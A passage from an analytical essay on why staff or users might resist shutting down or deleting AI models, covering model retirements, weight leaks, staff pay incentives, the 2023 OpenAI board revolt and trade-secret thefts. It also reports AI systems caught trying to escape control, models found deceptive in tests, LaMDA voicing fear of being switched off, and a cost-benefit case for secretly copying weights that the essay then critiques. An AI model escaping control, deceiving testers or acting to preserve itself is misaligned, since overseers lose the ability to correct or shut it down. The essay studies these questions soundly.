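So far, users have publicly shown much more attachment to particular models than staff have. OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o without warning when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested on social media, many describing the older model as a friend or confidant, and the company gave in within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models felt different from and stronger than their attachment to earlier technology. He called suddenly withdrawing models that people relied on in their work a mistake.

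Protests resumed when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on any given day. With hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people.

According to Wired, about 200 people attended a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet in a San Francisco warehouse in August 2025, the month after Anthropic retired the model. They laid offerings before mannequins representing different Claude models, listened to eulogies and ended the evening with a mock ritual to bring the model back. The event was partly a joke and partly a party, so the turnout doesn't show that all the guests believed a mind had died. But some speakers expressed sincere gratitude to the model, including one who credited it with changing the course of her life.

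Missing a companion is different from believing that it suffers. Someone who used GPT-4o for comfort every night has lost something even if the model never felt anything, and a good substitute would help. Someone who believes the model itself is a victim won't accept a substitute. The GPT-4o protests mixed these two complaints, so they are poor evidence of how many people believe the model suffers.

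Users and employees also have different means of resisting. Users reach a model only through the company's servers, so they cannot copy it and have to persuade the company to keep it running, as they did in August 2025. An employee with access to the weights could copy the model without the company's consent, and after such protests would know that many strangers would be grateful. There is no public sign that staff at OpenAI or Anthropic tried this for either model. They also had little reason to, because a retired model can stay in storage, as Anthropic has promised for its publicly released models.

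### Does a small chance of sentience justify disobedience?

An engineer who is less sure than Lemoine could still see a reason to save a model. Suppose deletion has a probability *p* of seriously harming the model, the harm would have size *H*, and keeping a secret copy has an expected cost *C*. The engineer might argue for keeping the copy whenever *p × H* is greater than *C*. If deletion would be as bad as a person's death, even a 1 per cent chance of that harm seems to outweigh the price of a hard drive. Keeping the copy also avoids an irreversible mistake, since the engineer can still delete it later.

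The argument is better than it may sound, because people often take precautions against unlikely but terrible harms, and it does not depend on any particular theory of consciousness. But *C* covers only the price of the drive. If the company is deleting the model because it is dangerous, *C* must also include the risk to other people if the copy gets out. So the argument works best for a harmless, outdated model, which a company has the least reason to delete.

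If a small chance of sentience were enough reason to save one version of a model, it would be enough reason to save nearly all of them, including every half-trained checkpoint that engineers routinely erase to free up space. Hardly anyone who wants to save a favourite model proposes this. They probably choose which model to save based more on its replies to them than on the chance that it can suffer.

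A system's own words are weak evidence about its feelings. Language models learn from human writing, much of which describes fear of death, so a model can describe that fear whether or not it feels anything. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Tiku that machines can generate words mindlessly, but people had not learned to stop "imagining a mind behind" them. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's work on AI ethics, wrote in *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient* (2022) that they had expected people to see minds in these systems.

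Lemoine's transcript supports their concern. Near the start, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient and asked if that was true, and LaMDA agreed. Later it said that spending time with friends and family made it happy, though it had no family. When Lemoine asked about such inventions, LaMDA answered that it was trying to empathise. If the system made up a family because people talk that way, it may have made up a fear of being turned off for the same reason.

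Tiku got a different answer when she asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It said that it did not, and that it thought of itself as an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine said LaMDA had assumed she wanted a robot because she had never treated it like a person. He may well be right, but the same explanation applies to the answers he had received. If LaMDA told people what they seemed to want to hear, its answers could not settle the question for either of them.

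None of this proves that LaMDA felt nothing. Google said there was "lots of evidence against" its being sentient, but the only evidence it gave in its public statements was that such systems imitate human conversation. A system could imitate talk of feelings and also have feelings. Lemoine's memo correctly noted that no conclusive test for sentience existed. Because the testimony is weak, there is reason to lower *p* and look for better evidence, such as research on what happens inside a model, but not to set *p* at zero.

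Even if a model can suffer, stopping it may not harm it. If it has experiences only while running, erasing its file when it is inactive causes no pain. Deletion could still wrong the model if it had an interest in continuing to exist, just as killing someone painlessly in their sleep wrongs them, but the ability to suffer does not establish that interest. If the model does suffer when it runs, anyone holding a rescued copy can make it suffer again by running it.

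It is also unclear whom a rescue would save. In his memo, Lemoine describes LaMDA as a system that generates many personas, whose traits can vary between conversations, and asks whether each might be separately sentient. If the personas are what can suffer, each may end when its conversation does, which happens constantly in ordinary use. Saving the weights would not bring back a particular persona without the record of its conversation. If the underlying model is what can suffer, one surviving copy might be enough, and a company could store it securely itself.

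The objection to one person deciding for everyone holds even if the engineer's estimate of *p* is reasonable. Suppose a hundred people can each copy a model, and they honestly disagree about whether it can suffer. The model survives if just one of them thinks it should, so the person with the most extreme view decides. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It applied to Google, where hundreds of people had talked to LaMDA and very few had concluded that it was sentient. If any one of them had been allowed to act alone, Lemoine's judgement would have outweighed all the others' combined.

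An engineer could reply that the company is also deciding for everyone, and that it has a financial interest in denying that its product can suffer. Majorities have also often been wrong about whose suffering counts. This is a good reason to bring in outsiders, and Lemoine made a similar point when he questioned whether Google should make all the choices. Secretly keeping a copy makes the problem worse because it moves the choice from a company to a single employee, whom nobody knows to question.

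Lemoine acted on the belief in another way, by putting his case to executives, then to colleagues, politicians and the press, and he lost his job. People can reasonably condemn his breaches of confidentiality, but anyone could examine his evidence, and most of those who did found it unconvincing. Google still had LaMDA and could change its mind about it.

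## Do people leak models because they believe in open science?

A researcher who is not especially attached to a model and doubts that it can suffer may still think it wrong to withhold or destroy it. Scientists publish their results so that others can check them, and many AI researchers think the same rule should apply to models. Some developers therefore release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run, study and retrain. Someone who believes strongly in this practice might leak a model that a company wants to keep private or delete. People have leaked the weights of at least two well-known models, but the leakers have not publicly explained why.

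### Why share weights, and why not

Outsiders who can only chat with a model see its answers but not what happens inside it. The company can also change or withdraw the model, which prevents anyone from repeating an earlier study. Meta, Facebook's parent company, argued in 2023 that restricted access had held back research into how language models work and how to fix their faults, according to Vincent (2023), in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Another argument is that open releases are fairer, because without them a few companies decide who may work with the technology. Stability AI (2023), which helped develop the image generator Stable Diffusion, told Congress that open releases let developers freely use and adapt a model to build something new.

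Deletion strengthens the scientific complaint. If published findings depend on a model, erasing every copy means nobody can ever check them on the same system. A model that deceived its testers may be especially worth studying, because researchers want to know how it came to do so.

The main argument against release is that nobody can recall the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a flaw or block an abusive user, but it can't do either for a copy on a stranger's computer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2023 that the more models there are in circulation, "the more you're rolling the dice" on somebody finding a dangerous ability in one of them, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

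A company can release a model later but cannot take back a release, so waiting is safer when nobody knows how dangerous the model is. Deletion cannot be undone either, so the same reasoning favours storing the model securely over deleting it, provided the company can guard it. The company could let outside researchers study the model on its own machines, which would preserve much of the scientific value without giving everyone the weights. The researchers could fairly object that the company would then choose which critics could study its model.

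The dispute continued in 2026, when most of the largest technology companies backed an open letter against banning open-weight models. Anthropic answered that it had never sought a ban but wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, replied that mandatory testing amounted to a ban. That depends on how strict the test is. Anyone can train the safeguards out of an open model, so a strict test might allow only weak open models to be released.

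### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers for non-commercial use and decided on applications case by case. Academics and people in government, civil society and industrial laboratories could apply, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

About a week later, a user called "llamanon" posted the smallest and largest models on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023). The files were shared as a torrent, which lets people who download a file share pieces of it with each other, so there is no central server to switch off. Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to mock the application process, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the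 Public, Thanks To 4chan*.

Meta did not deny the leak. It acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but said its approach still balanced responsibility and openness. Vice also reported that Meta appeared to be asking websites to take the model down. In a takedown request to GitHub, Meta alleged copyright infringement.

In June, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter, reproduced in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), they granted that open models can help researchers find weaknesses and can stop a few companies from dominating the field. But they thought Meta should have expected the model to spread, given the "seemingly minimal" protections. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether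 it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own systems instead. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but said at a company meeting that Meta remained committed to "an open science-based approach to AI research".

Nobody has publicly established who llamanon was, how they got the files or why they posted them. They may have been an approved researcher, a colleague of one, or somebody who lied on an application. Belief in open science would explain the leak, but so would wanting to impress the other chatbot enthusiasts in the discussion thread where llamanon posted. Whoever made the joke on GitHub seems to have been impatient with Meta's restrictions on access, but that person was not necessarily the leaker.

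### Miqu, January 2024

The second leak came from an insider at a partner company. On about 28 January 2024, an account called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model to Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing AI models, and an anonymous 4chan user posted a link to it the same day. VentureBeat reported that on one test the model came close to GPT-4, then widely considered the best available. People began to suspect that the model belonged to Mistral, a French AI company.

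Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this within days. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model in compressed form. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that makes a file recognisable. This may have helped Mistral trace it to the customer, though Mensch did not say so.

His response was mild. He joked in a comment under the upload that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* found no sign that the company planned to have the model removed. Mistral had little to lose, because it had built the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, had made better ones since, and got free publicity from the leak. But if Mainemelis is right that companies sustain disobedience by tolerating some of it, other customers' employees may have concluded that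 leaking a model was not very serious.

The closest thing to a documented motive in either leak is Mensch's description of the leaker as "over-enthusiastic", and Mensch had an interest in playing down the matter. The employee may have been enthusiastic about open science, about this particular model or about getting attention.

Neither leaker defied an order to delete anything. Meta was distributing LLaMA to researchers at the time, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed its model "quite openly". The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed theft of weights, which is consistent with these leaks only if theft means taking weights from the developer's own systems. Meta and Mistral had already given the files to people outside their companies.

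### Copies that outlived a withdrawal

Outsiders have kept copies of models after their makers withdrew them. On 15 April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and took it down a few hours later. The team said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or harmful text. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve models before publication, according to a report quoted on Slashdot. Before the takedown, several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 and uploaded it elsewhere, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could ever remove it from the internet. One outside copy was still online in July 2026.

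The people who saved the model said little about their reasons. gobean (2024), one of the uploaders, wrote that they had downloaded the weights on release day and trusted only that copy to match the original. This detail matters for reproducing results, but it doesn't explain why gobean wanted to keep the model. OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, had a commercial reason, because it had just added WizardLM-2 to its service when Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI then published *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. An outsider with the weights could do a safety check that the model's maker had skipped, as supporters of open models would hope.

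VibeVoice, Microsoft's text-to-speech system, lasted slightly longer. It can generate a 90-minute conversation between up to four speakers, which is useful for podcasts but also for faking people's voices. Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025 and had removed the code by 5 September. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) explains that some people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". Users had made a backup the day before, when the whole project briefly disappeared. The withdrawal was also incomplete, since Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still listed the weights of a smaller version in 2026.

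These people kept files that Microsoft had offered them, so they were not insiders resisting an order. But the cases show that an insider who publishes a model for just one afternoon can leave the company unable to delete it, and can call the release a mistake. There is no sign that the WizardLM team did this deliberately. It apologised, explained that it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new process, and took the files down.

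### Runway and Stability AI disagree in public

In October 2022, two partners, Runway and Stability AI, disagreed about whether a release was a leak. Runway, which makes AI tools for artists and film-makers, published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face. Stability AI, which had provided computing power, called it a leak of its intellectual property and asked the site to take it down. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, asked both companies in *Legal issue(s)* to explain themselves, publicly if possible.

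Runway's chief executive replied that nobody had breached any rights. He wrote that researchers at Runway and the University of Munich had developed Stable Diffusion, that it already had an open licence, and that Stability had donated the computing power to retrain it. Stability then withdrew its request.

Some users in the same discussion speculated that Stability had delayed the model to make it harder to create sexual images and faked pictures of real people, while others accused Runway of breaking an agreement. Runway confirmed neither theory in its statement. It said its motive was its mission to "empower anyone to create the impossible", which sounds more like marketing than open science. Runway also stood to gain from being known as the maker of a popular model.

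Both companies said they believed in open release, and Stability repeated this to Congress the following year. They disagreed about who could decide when to publish, and a belief in openness did not settle that. A similar dispute could arise over deletion if two organisations build a model together and each holds a copy.

Those who wanted to wait had reason to worry. Version 1.5 was later "particularly implicated" in producing child sexual abuse images, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Holding it back would probably have prevented only some of these images, because version 1.4 was already public.

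### A student who changed his mind

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text. It released only a much smaller version at first because it feared people would use the full model for spam and fake news. Connor Leahy, a student, spent about 200 hours building his own copy of the full model with free computing power from Google, and announced that he would publish it on 1 July.

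Leahy took nothing from OpenAI, so this was not a leak, but he did intend to overturn the company's decision on his own. He explained his reasons in 11,000 words and asked readers to prove him wrong. One reason was that releasing the model might help society learn to deal with misinformation. The LessWrong post *The Hacker Learns to Trust* collects what he wrote.

Three people then at OpenAI, including Clark, talked with Leahy for an hour. He found them respectful and learned that the company had debated the question more than its announcement suggested, but he still meant to publish. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit. He came to think that researchers needed to get into the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before somebody eventually built something truly dangerous, and that this mattered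 more than the dangers of GPT-2. Six days after his first essay, Leahy announced that he would not release the model, though he still stood by most of what he had written about it.

Leahy gave up less than he had first thought, because his copy turned out to be weaker than even the small version that OpenAI had already released. Some commenters on LessWrong suspected that embarrassment, or the attention of well-known researchers, had influenced him, and Leahy agreed that the gesture was symbolic. But the hour with OpenAI had not changed his decision, which counts against the idea that he only wanted important people to notice him. He later co-founded EleutherAI, a group that published open models, and has since become a prominent campaigner on the risk of human extinction from AI.

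Persuasion also had to work on everyone who could copy GPT-2, because a single team could release a version even if all the others held back. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) notes that Hugging Face decided against releasing the large model. But two researchers at Brown University built their own version later that year and published the weights. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote that they wanted others to be able to build on the model and improve it, and that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to replicate. OpenAI released the full model itself in November.

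### Reports from 2026

In April 2026 a small group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. According to AllSides' *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location partly from information hackers had taken from another company. They used the model but apparently did not copy its weights, so Anthropic could still have cut off their access or deleted the model.

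In October, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. Tucker (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that the company had no indication that he had taken model weights. The criminal complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings, but bugging a room has no obvious connection with open science.

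In November, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, posted *numbat*, a set of files presented as a checkpoint of Anthropic's next large model. The uploader invited others to copy the files and refused to discuss their source. As evidence, the uploader said that the files were consistent with one another and with a code name from an earlier leak of Anthropic's software, but a forger could have arranged both. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. He added that the delay was not caused by a security incident or a credible concern about one (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*). His statement was not about this upload, but it makes a genuine leak less likely. Even if the files are real, the uploader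 gave no motive beyond wanting more copies to exist.

### How much does open science explain?

In these cases, the people who gave open-science reasons acted publicly and shared models they had built or helped to build. The Brown team is the clearest example, and Leahy had planned to do the same. Explaining a leak could help identify the leaker, so leakers' silence doesn't rule out this motive. Open science is a plausible explanation for the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, but nobody has documented it for either. No insider is known to have published weights to save them from deletion.

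Open-science beliefs explain leaks better than they explain secretly keeping a copy, because other scientists can't check a model they don't have. They could still explain why someone keeps a copy if that person is waiting for a safe moment to publish it. Researchers with these beliefs can also act on them lawfully by taking a job at one of the many companies and universities that release their weights, but this would not save a model that their current employer has decided to delete.

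## How do money and careers make a system hard to shut down?

People can have a lot to lose from a shutdown even if they feel no attachment to the model, doubt that it can suffer and have no strong views on open science. Their savings may be in the company's shares, and their next promotion may depend on a launch.

### What staff stand to lose

AI companies usually pay staff partly in shares or similar rights, whose value depends on what investors expect the company to earn. The sums can be large. *Complaint* (2025), filed by Elon Musk's AI company xAI in its lawsuit against former engineer Xuechen Li, says that Li joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 engineers and sold about $7 million of his shares in the summer of 2025.

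Suppose an engineer holds shares worth $2 million, and withdrawing the company's main model would cut their value by 30 per cent, or $600,000. If the company keeps selling the model, there is some chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless. An engineer who cared only about money would want to withdraw the model only if that chance was above 30 per cent, however many people the disaster would hurt, because the engineer can't lose more than $2 million. Few people think only about money, but the example shows how a shareholder can accept a risk that the people exposed to it would not.

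The loss also depends on what the company stops. Deleting an old model that hardly anyone pays for costs shareholders almost nothing.

Bonuses and promotions can matter more than shares to someone who joined recently. If managers reward launches, a team may have little to show for a year's work when the company cancels its model. The pressure to launch is greatest just before the launch, when the last safety test results come in. A company could reduce this pressure by treating a well-founded cancellation as a success for the people who found the problem.

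Researchers also build reputations on particular models, so they can lose follow-up papers and credit for the underlying method if a model is deleted. Scientists in other fields have faced similar pressure. In 1978, researchers at a Birmingham smallpox laboratory were trying to finish their work before the laboratory closed.

Finally, staff may fear that a rival will overtake them and win their customers. They can argue that stopping makes the world more dangerous if a less careful company would then take the lead. Anthropic used a version of this argument to justify rewriting its safety policy in February 2026. The argument may be correct, but the fear is hard to separate from self-interest, because continuing also protects the value of the engineers' shares. People tend to examine a conclusion less carefully when they profit from it.

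Financial and career incentives give people reasons to argue against a shutdown or delay it, but hardly any reason to keep a secret copy. A model on an engineer's private drive earns the company nothing, so it does not restore the share price or the engineer's bonus. If the company finds the copy, the engineer may lose their job and their shares. Secretly copying a model makes financial sense only if the engineer plans to sell it or use it elsewhere.

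### The revolt at OpenAI

The best-known revolt by an AI company's staff was over the dismissal of a chief executive. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran a non-profit that controlled the business, and its duty was to make sure that advanced AI benefited humanity, regardless of the effect on investors. The board had not proposed to delete or withdraw any model.

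Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, soon offered to hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. On Monday, employees sent the board a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised to match their pay. By Wednesday OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

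The letter also accused the board of telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, recalled executives warning that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said that Helen Toner, another director, replied that it would be consistent, and he thought she had put it even more directly. Musk lost the lawsuit in May 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

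Toner's position is defensible. There must be some circumstances in which a non-profit that exists to make AI benefit humanity should let its company fail, and a board that ruled this out could hardly order the company to give up its most profitable model. But she was talking to people whose jobs and savings depended on the company. Sutskever testified that he had not expected staff to cheer Altman's removal or to feel strongly about it. Directors who order a shutdown could misjudge their staff as badly.

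Money was plainly one reason to sign. Investors were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft's offer also meant that employees who threatened to leave had much less to lose, although matching their pay might not have made up for the lost value of their OpenAI shares. Because over 90 per cent of staff signed, checking whether people with more shares were more likely to sign would reveal little about the influence of money.

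Loyalty and fear for the company also played a part. In a 2024 interview, Toner said that some employees had been about to make a lot of money, while others loved their team, didn't want to lose their jobs or cared about the work. She added that people were afraid to oppose Altman, though her account of that fear needs some caution because she was on the losing side. Three days after the dismissal, Sutskever said he regretted his part in it and signed the letter. He had earlier written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, so he probably didn't sign out of personal loyalty. He more likely feared that OpenAI would fall apart, though he also had a financial stake in the company.

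The third explanation is that the board gave staff almost no reasons. The signatories complained that they had repeatedly asked for specific facts and had never received written evidence. The board did not show them Sutskever's memo. A law firm later reviewed the affair for OpenAI and concluded that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security.

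Nearly all the employees joined the revolt, probably mainly because the board had not explained its decision. Nobody had shown them a documented danger to weigh against their shares. Some would surely have hesitated to sign if the board had published test results showing that a model was about to cause serious harm. The case therefore shows that staff can reverse a decision that is unexplained and would cost them money, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could reverse a shutdown backed by good reasons.

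A mass resignation is also less effective at stopping a board from deleting a model than at stopping it from running a product. A product needs hundreds of people to keep it going, but deleting a model takes only a few, so a determined board could have the weights erased while everyone else was leaving. Even that might have failed at OpenAI, because Microsoft ran the models on its own servers and had a licence to use the technology. The board could have ruined the company without getting rid of its systems.

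### Engineers accused of taking company secrets

Some engineers have taken confidential material from AI companies, apparently more for money or a new job than out of loyalty to a model. The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. He copied more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. The pages explained how to build and run the systems that train large models, including Google's specialised AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Prosecutors did not say the pages contained a model's weights.

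Ding had business plans for the material. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young company in China, and by early 2023 he was founding his own company and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs to build his own AI supercomputer. He moved the files to his personal computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

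In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft will do so. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August. In his view, the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The seven theft convictions stand, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

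Ding does not seem to have been very good at profiting from the theft, which the judge called "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. His lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, citing the judge's finding that he had never used the documents to build a product, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison less one day. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). By October he was appealing his conviction, and the US State Department had imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret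 theft*.

The claims against Li are still unproven. xAI claims that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system on 25 July 2025, the day he received the money from his second share sale. He resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the accusation as the theft of the "entire code base", meaning the company's software. Li had helped to develop and train Grok, xAI's main model. The company counts model weights among its trade secrets, but it describes what he allegedly took broadly, as "cutting-edge AI technologies".

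xAI also alleges something close to secret retention. Its contracts require departing employees to return confidential material and permanently delete any copies on their own devices. On his last day, 1 August, Li signed a certificate that he had complied. Ten days later, xAI found signs of the copying during a routine review of its security logs. The company says that Li then admitted in writing, with his lawyer present, that he had taken files and tried to hide it, but that he withheld the password to the most important account. Li has denied wrongdoing, according to Claims Journal.

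Nobody has established Li's motive. xAI emphasises how much the files could help OpenAI, which fits the timing but doesn't prove that he meant to hand them over. Judge Rita Lin found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything or that its engineers knew he might have done so. She dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI in June 2026 and barred xAI from refiling it. The suit against Li himself was still going on then.

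Li's case also shows how a court can make a career incentive favor deletion. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Judge Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted. This gave him a strong professional reason to help xAI find every copy. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis of the dispute by the law firm Beck Reed Riden.

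Both cases resemble those in the CERT study, where many insiders took material to a new job or business. Google and xAI wanted to keep what they accused the engineers of taking, so neither man was trying to save anything from destruction. Software and chip designs may be more useful than weights to someone starting a company or changing jobs, because they help build the next model, while a copied model soon becomes outdated. A very capable model that its developer is deleting as dangerous could be an exception. If no competitor has anything like it, a copy could be worth a great deal to a buyer willing to break the law.

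### Would evidence of danger persuade a company to stop?

Executives have shares and reputations too, so a company may decide to keep a dangerous model before any engineer is ordered to shut it down. Buck Shlegeris, who had persuaded Connor Leahy not to publish his copy of GPT-2 and now runs Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, considered such a decision in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (August 2024). He imagined a company whose models do most of its research. Staff catch one trying to escape the company's control, and some want to withdraw it and go back to a weaker model until they understand what happened.

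Shlegeris expects their colleagues to have plausible answers. They could say that this was a single strange incident that nobody can reproduce exactly, and that the model made obvious mistakes and may have been imitating stories about escaping AI. Engineers have since trained it not to behave this way in similar situations, they could add, and it now passes the tests. They could also argue that other companies are only months behind and may be less careful, so stopping could hand them the lead. The company could carry on without any of these people lying or being greedy.

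The argument is persuasive because training a model on the cases where it misbehaved may fix the problem, or may only teach it to behave well in situations that look like a test. More evidence could help distinguish the two, but collecting it takes time, and the company uses the model in the meantime. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* therefore recommends planning for companies that "knowingly deploy scheming models", meaning models that secretly work against their developers. Shlegeris's argument is about the company's decision, not about whether staff would disobey an order to withdraw the model.

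Companies sometimes act on bad results even when a launch is at stake. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to launch in October, after tests found deception and unauthorised actions. That year, Anthropic also limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners and later delayed training its next model, partly to improve security. These decisions presumably cost both companies money.

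These decisions were still much easier than the one Shlegeris imagined. GPT-6.1 Astra had no customers yet, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so the company gave up an improvement but kept its existing business. Cancelling the launch did not require OpenAI's researchers to stop using the model. Anthropic and its partners kept using Mythos Preview, and Anthropic only postponed the next model. Neither company announced that it would destroy a model's weights. These cases show that evidence can persuade companies to wait or restrict access, but not whether a company would give up a model that its own research depends on.

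Customer complaints can make it harder for a company to keep a model withdrawn, as happened with GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI had withdrawn that model for reasons other than safety, so it could easily defend bringing it back. A company that withdrew a popular model over a disputed test result would face the same complaints and probably lose revenue, while the danger remained uncertain.

### Preventing an order is easier than defying it

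Money and career concerns can make staff resist a shutdown order or make managers less likely to give one. The evidence for the second effect is much stronger. No AI company employee is publicly known to have defied a deletion order to protect shares, a bonus or a job. The revolt at OpenAI comes closest, but its staff were trying to overturn a decision about who ran the company. Directors who remember it may now hesitate before ordering anything that would cost employees a lot of money.

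The influence of money and careers is hard to observe, because a shutdown order that is never given usually leaves no record. Executives may also keep a model for good reasons, such as weak evidence of danger or a real risk that a less careful rival would benefit. But someone who wants to protect the value of their shares can question the test results, ask for another review or warn about competitors. These are all easier than hiding a file, and they are lawful and sometimes right.

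Restricting who can copy the weights doesn't change what insiders gain from a launch. It would help more to have people who don't gain from the launch decide whether it goes ahead, and to agree beforehand which test results would stop it. Outside trustees or regulators could make that decision without owning shares in the company, but they would usually have to rely on test results from employees who own shares.

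## What happened when laboratories were told to destroy dangerous stocks?

Governments and health bodies have several times told laboratories to destroy poisons or viruses. Most laboratories complied, but some stocks survived, for reasons ranging from disobedience to forgetfulness. These cases resemble the deletion of an AI model more than the thefts from Google or the one xAI alleges do, because the people in charge wanted the material gone.

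### The CIA's shellfish toxin

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. On 14 February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, poisons that living things produce, and ordered the destruction of all stocks except those needed for defensive research. Since 1952 the CIA had paid for work on such materials at Fort Detrick, an Army laboratory in Maryland, where the Army kept a stockpile for the agency. The stockpile included shellfish toxin, a fast-acting nerve poison. The CIA had issued it for an operation only once, in 1960, to a spy plane pilot so that he could avoid being taken alive, but he did not use it.

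On 20 May 1975, CIA staff searching a little-used vault in an agency building found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, roughly two teaspoons. One CIA official estimated that this amount could kill at least 14,000 people if they swallowed it. The Church Committee's *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976) records three days of Senate hearings on how the toxin got there. Edward Schantz, a former Defense Department scientist, told the committee that 11 grams was about a third of all the shellfish toxin ever produced.

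In early 1970, Nathan Gordon, a chemist, headed the small CIA branch responsible for the stockpile. That February he drafted a memorandum telling the agency's director, Richard Helms, that if he wanted to keep the materials, a private laboratory in Baltimore could store them for no more than $75,000 a year. Gordon's division chief, Sidney Gottlieb, decided to end the project instead of sending the memorandum. Gordon then told the Army to do whatever it saw fit with the CIA's holdings.

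Until then, Gordon had put the question to his superiors and accepted their answer. Some days later, he testified, an Army project officer telephoned to ask whether the CIA wanted to keep its 5 grams of shellfish toxin before the Army listed the stockpile for destruction. Gordon consulted his own project officer and a technical consultant, then accepted the offer and told none of his superiors. Somebody carried the toxin by hand to the CIA's vault and put it in a freezer.

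### Why Gordon's staff kept it

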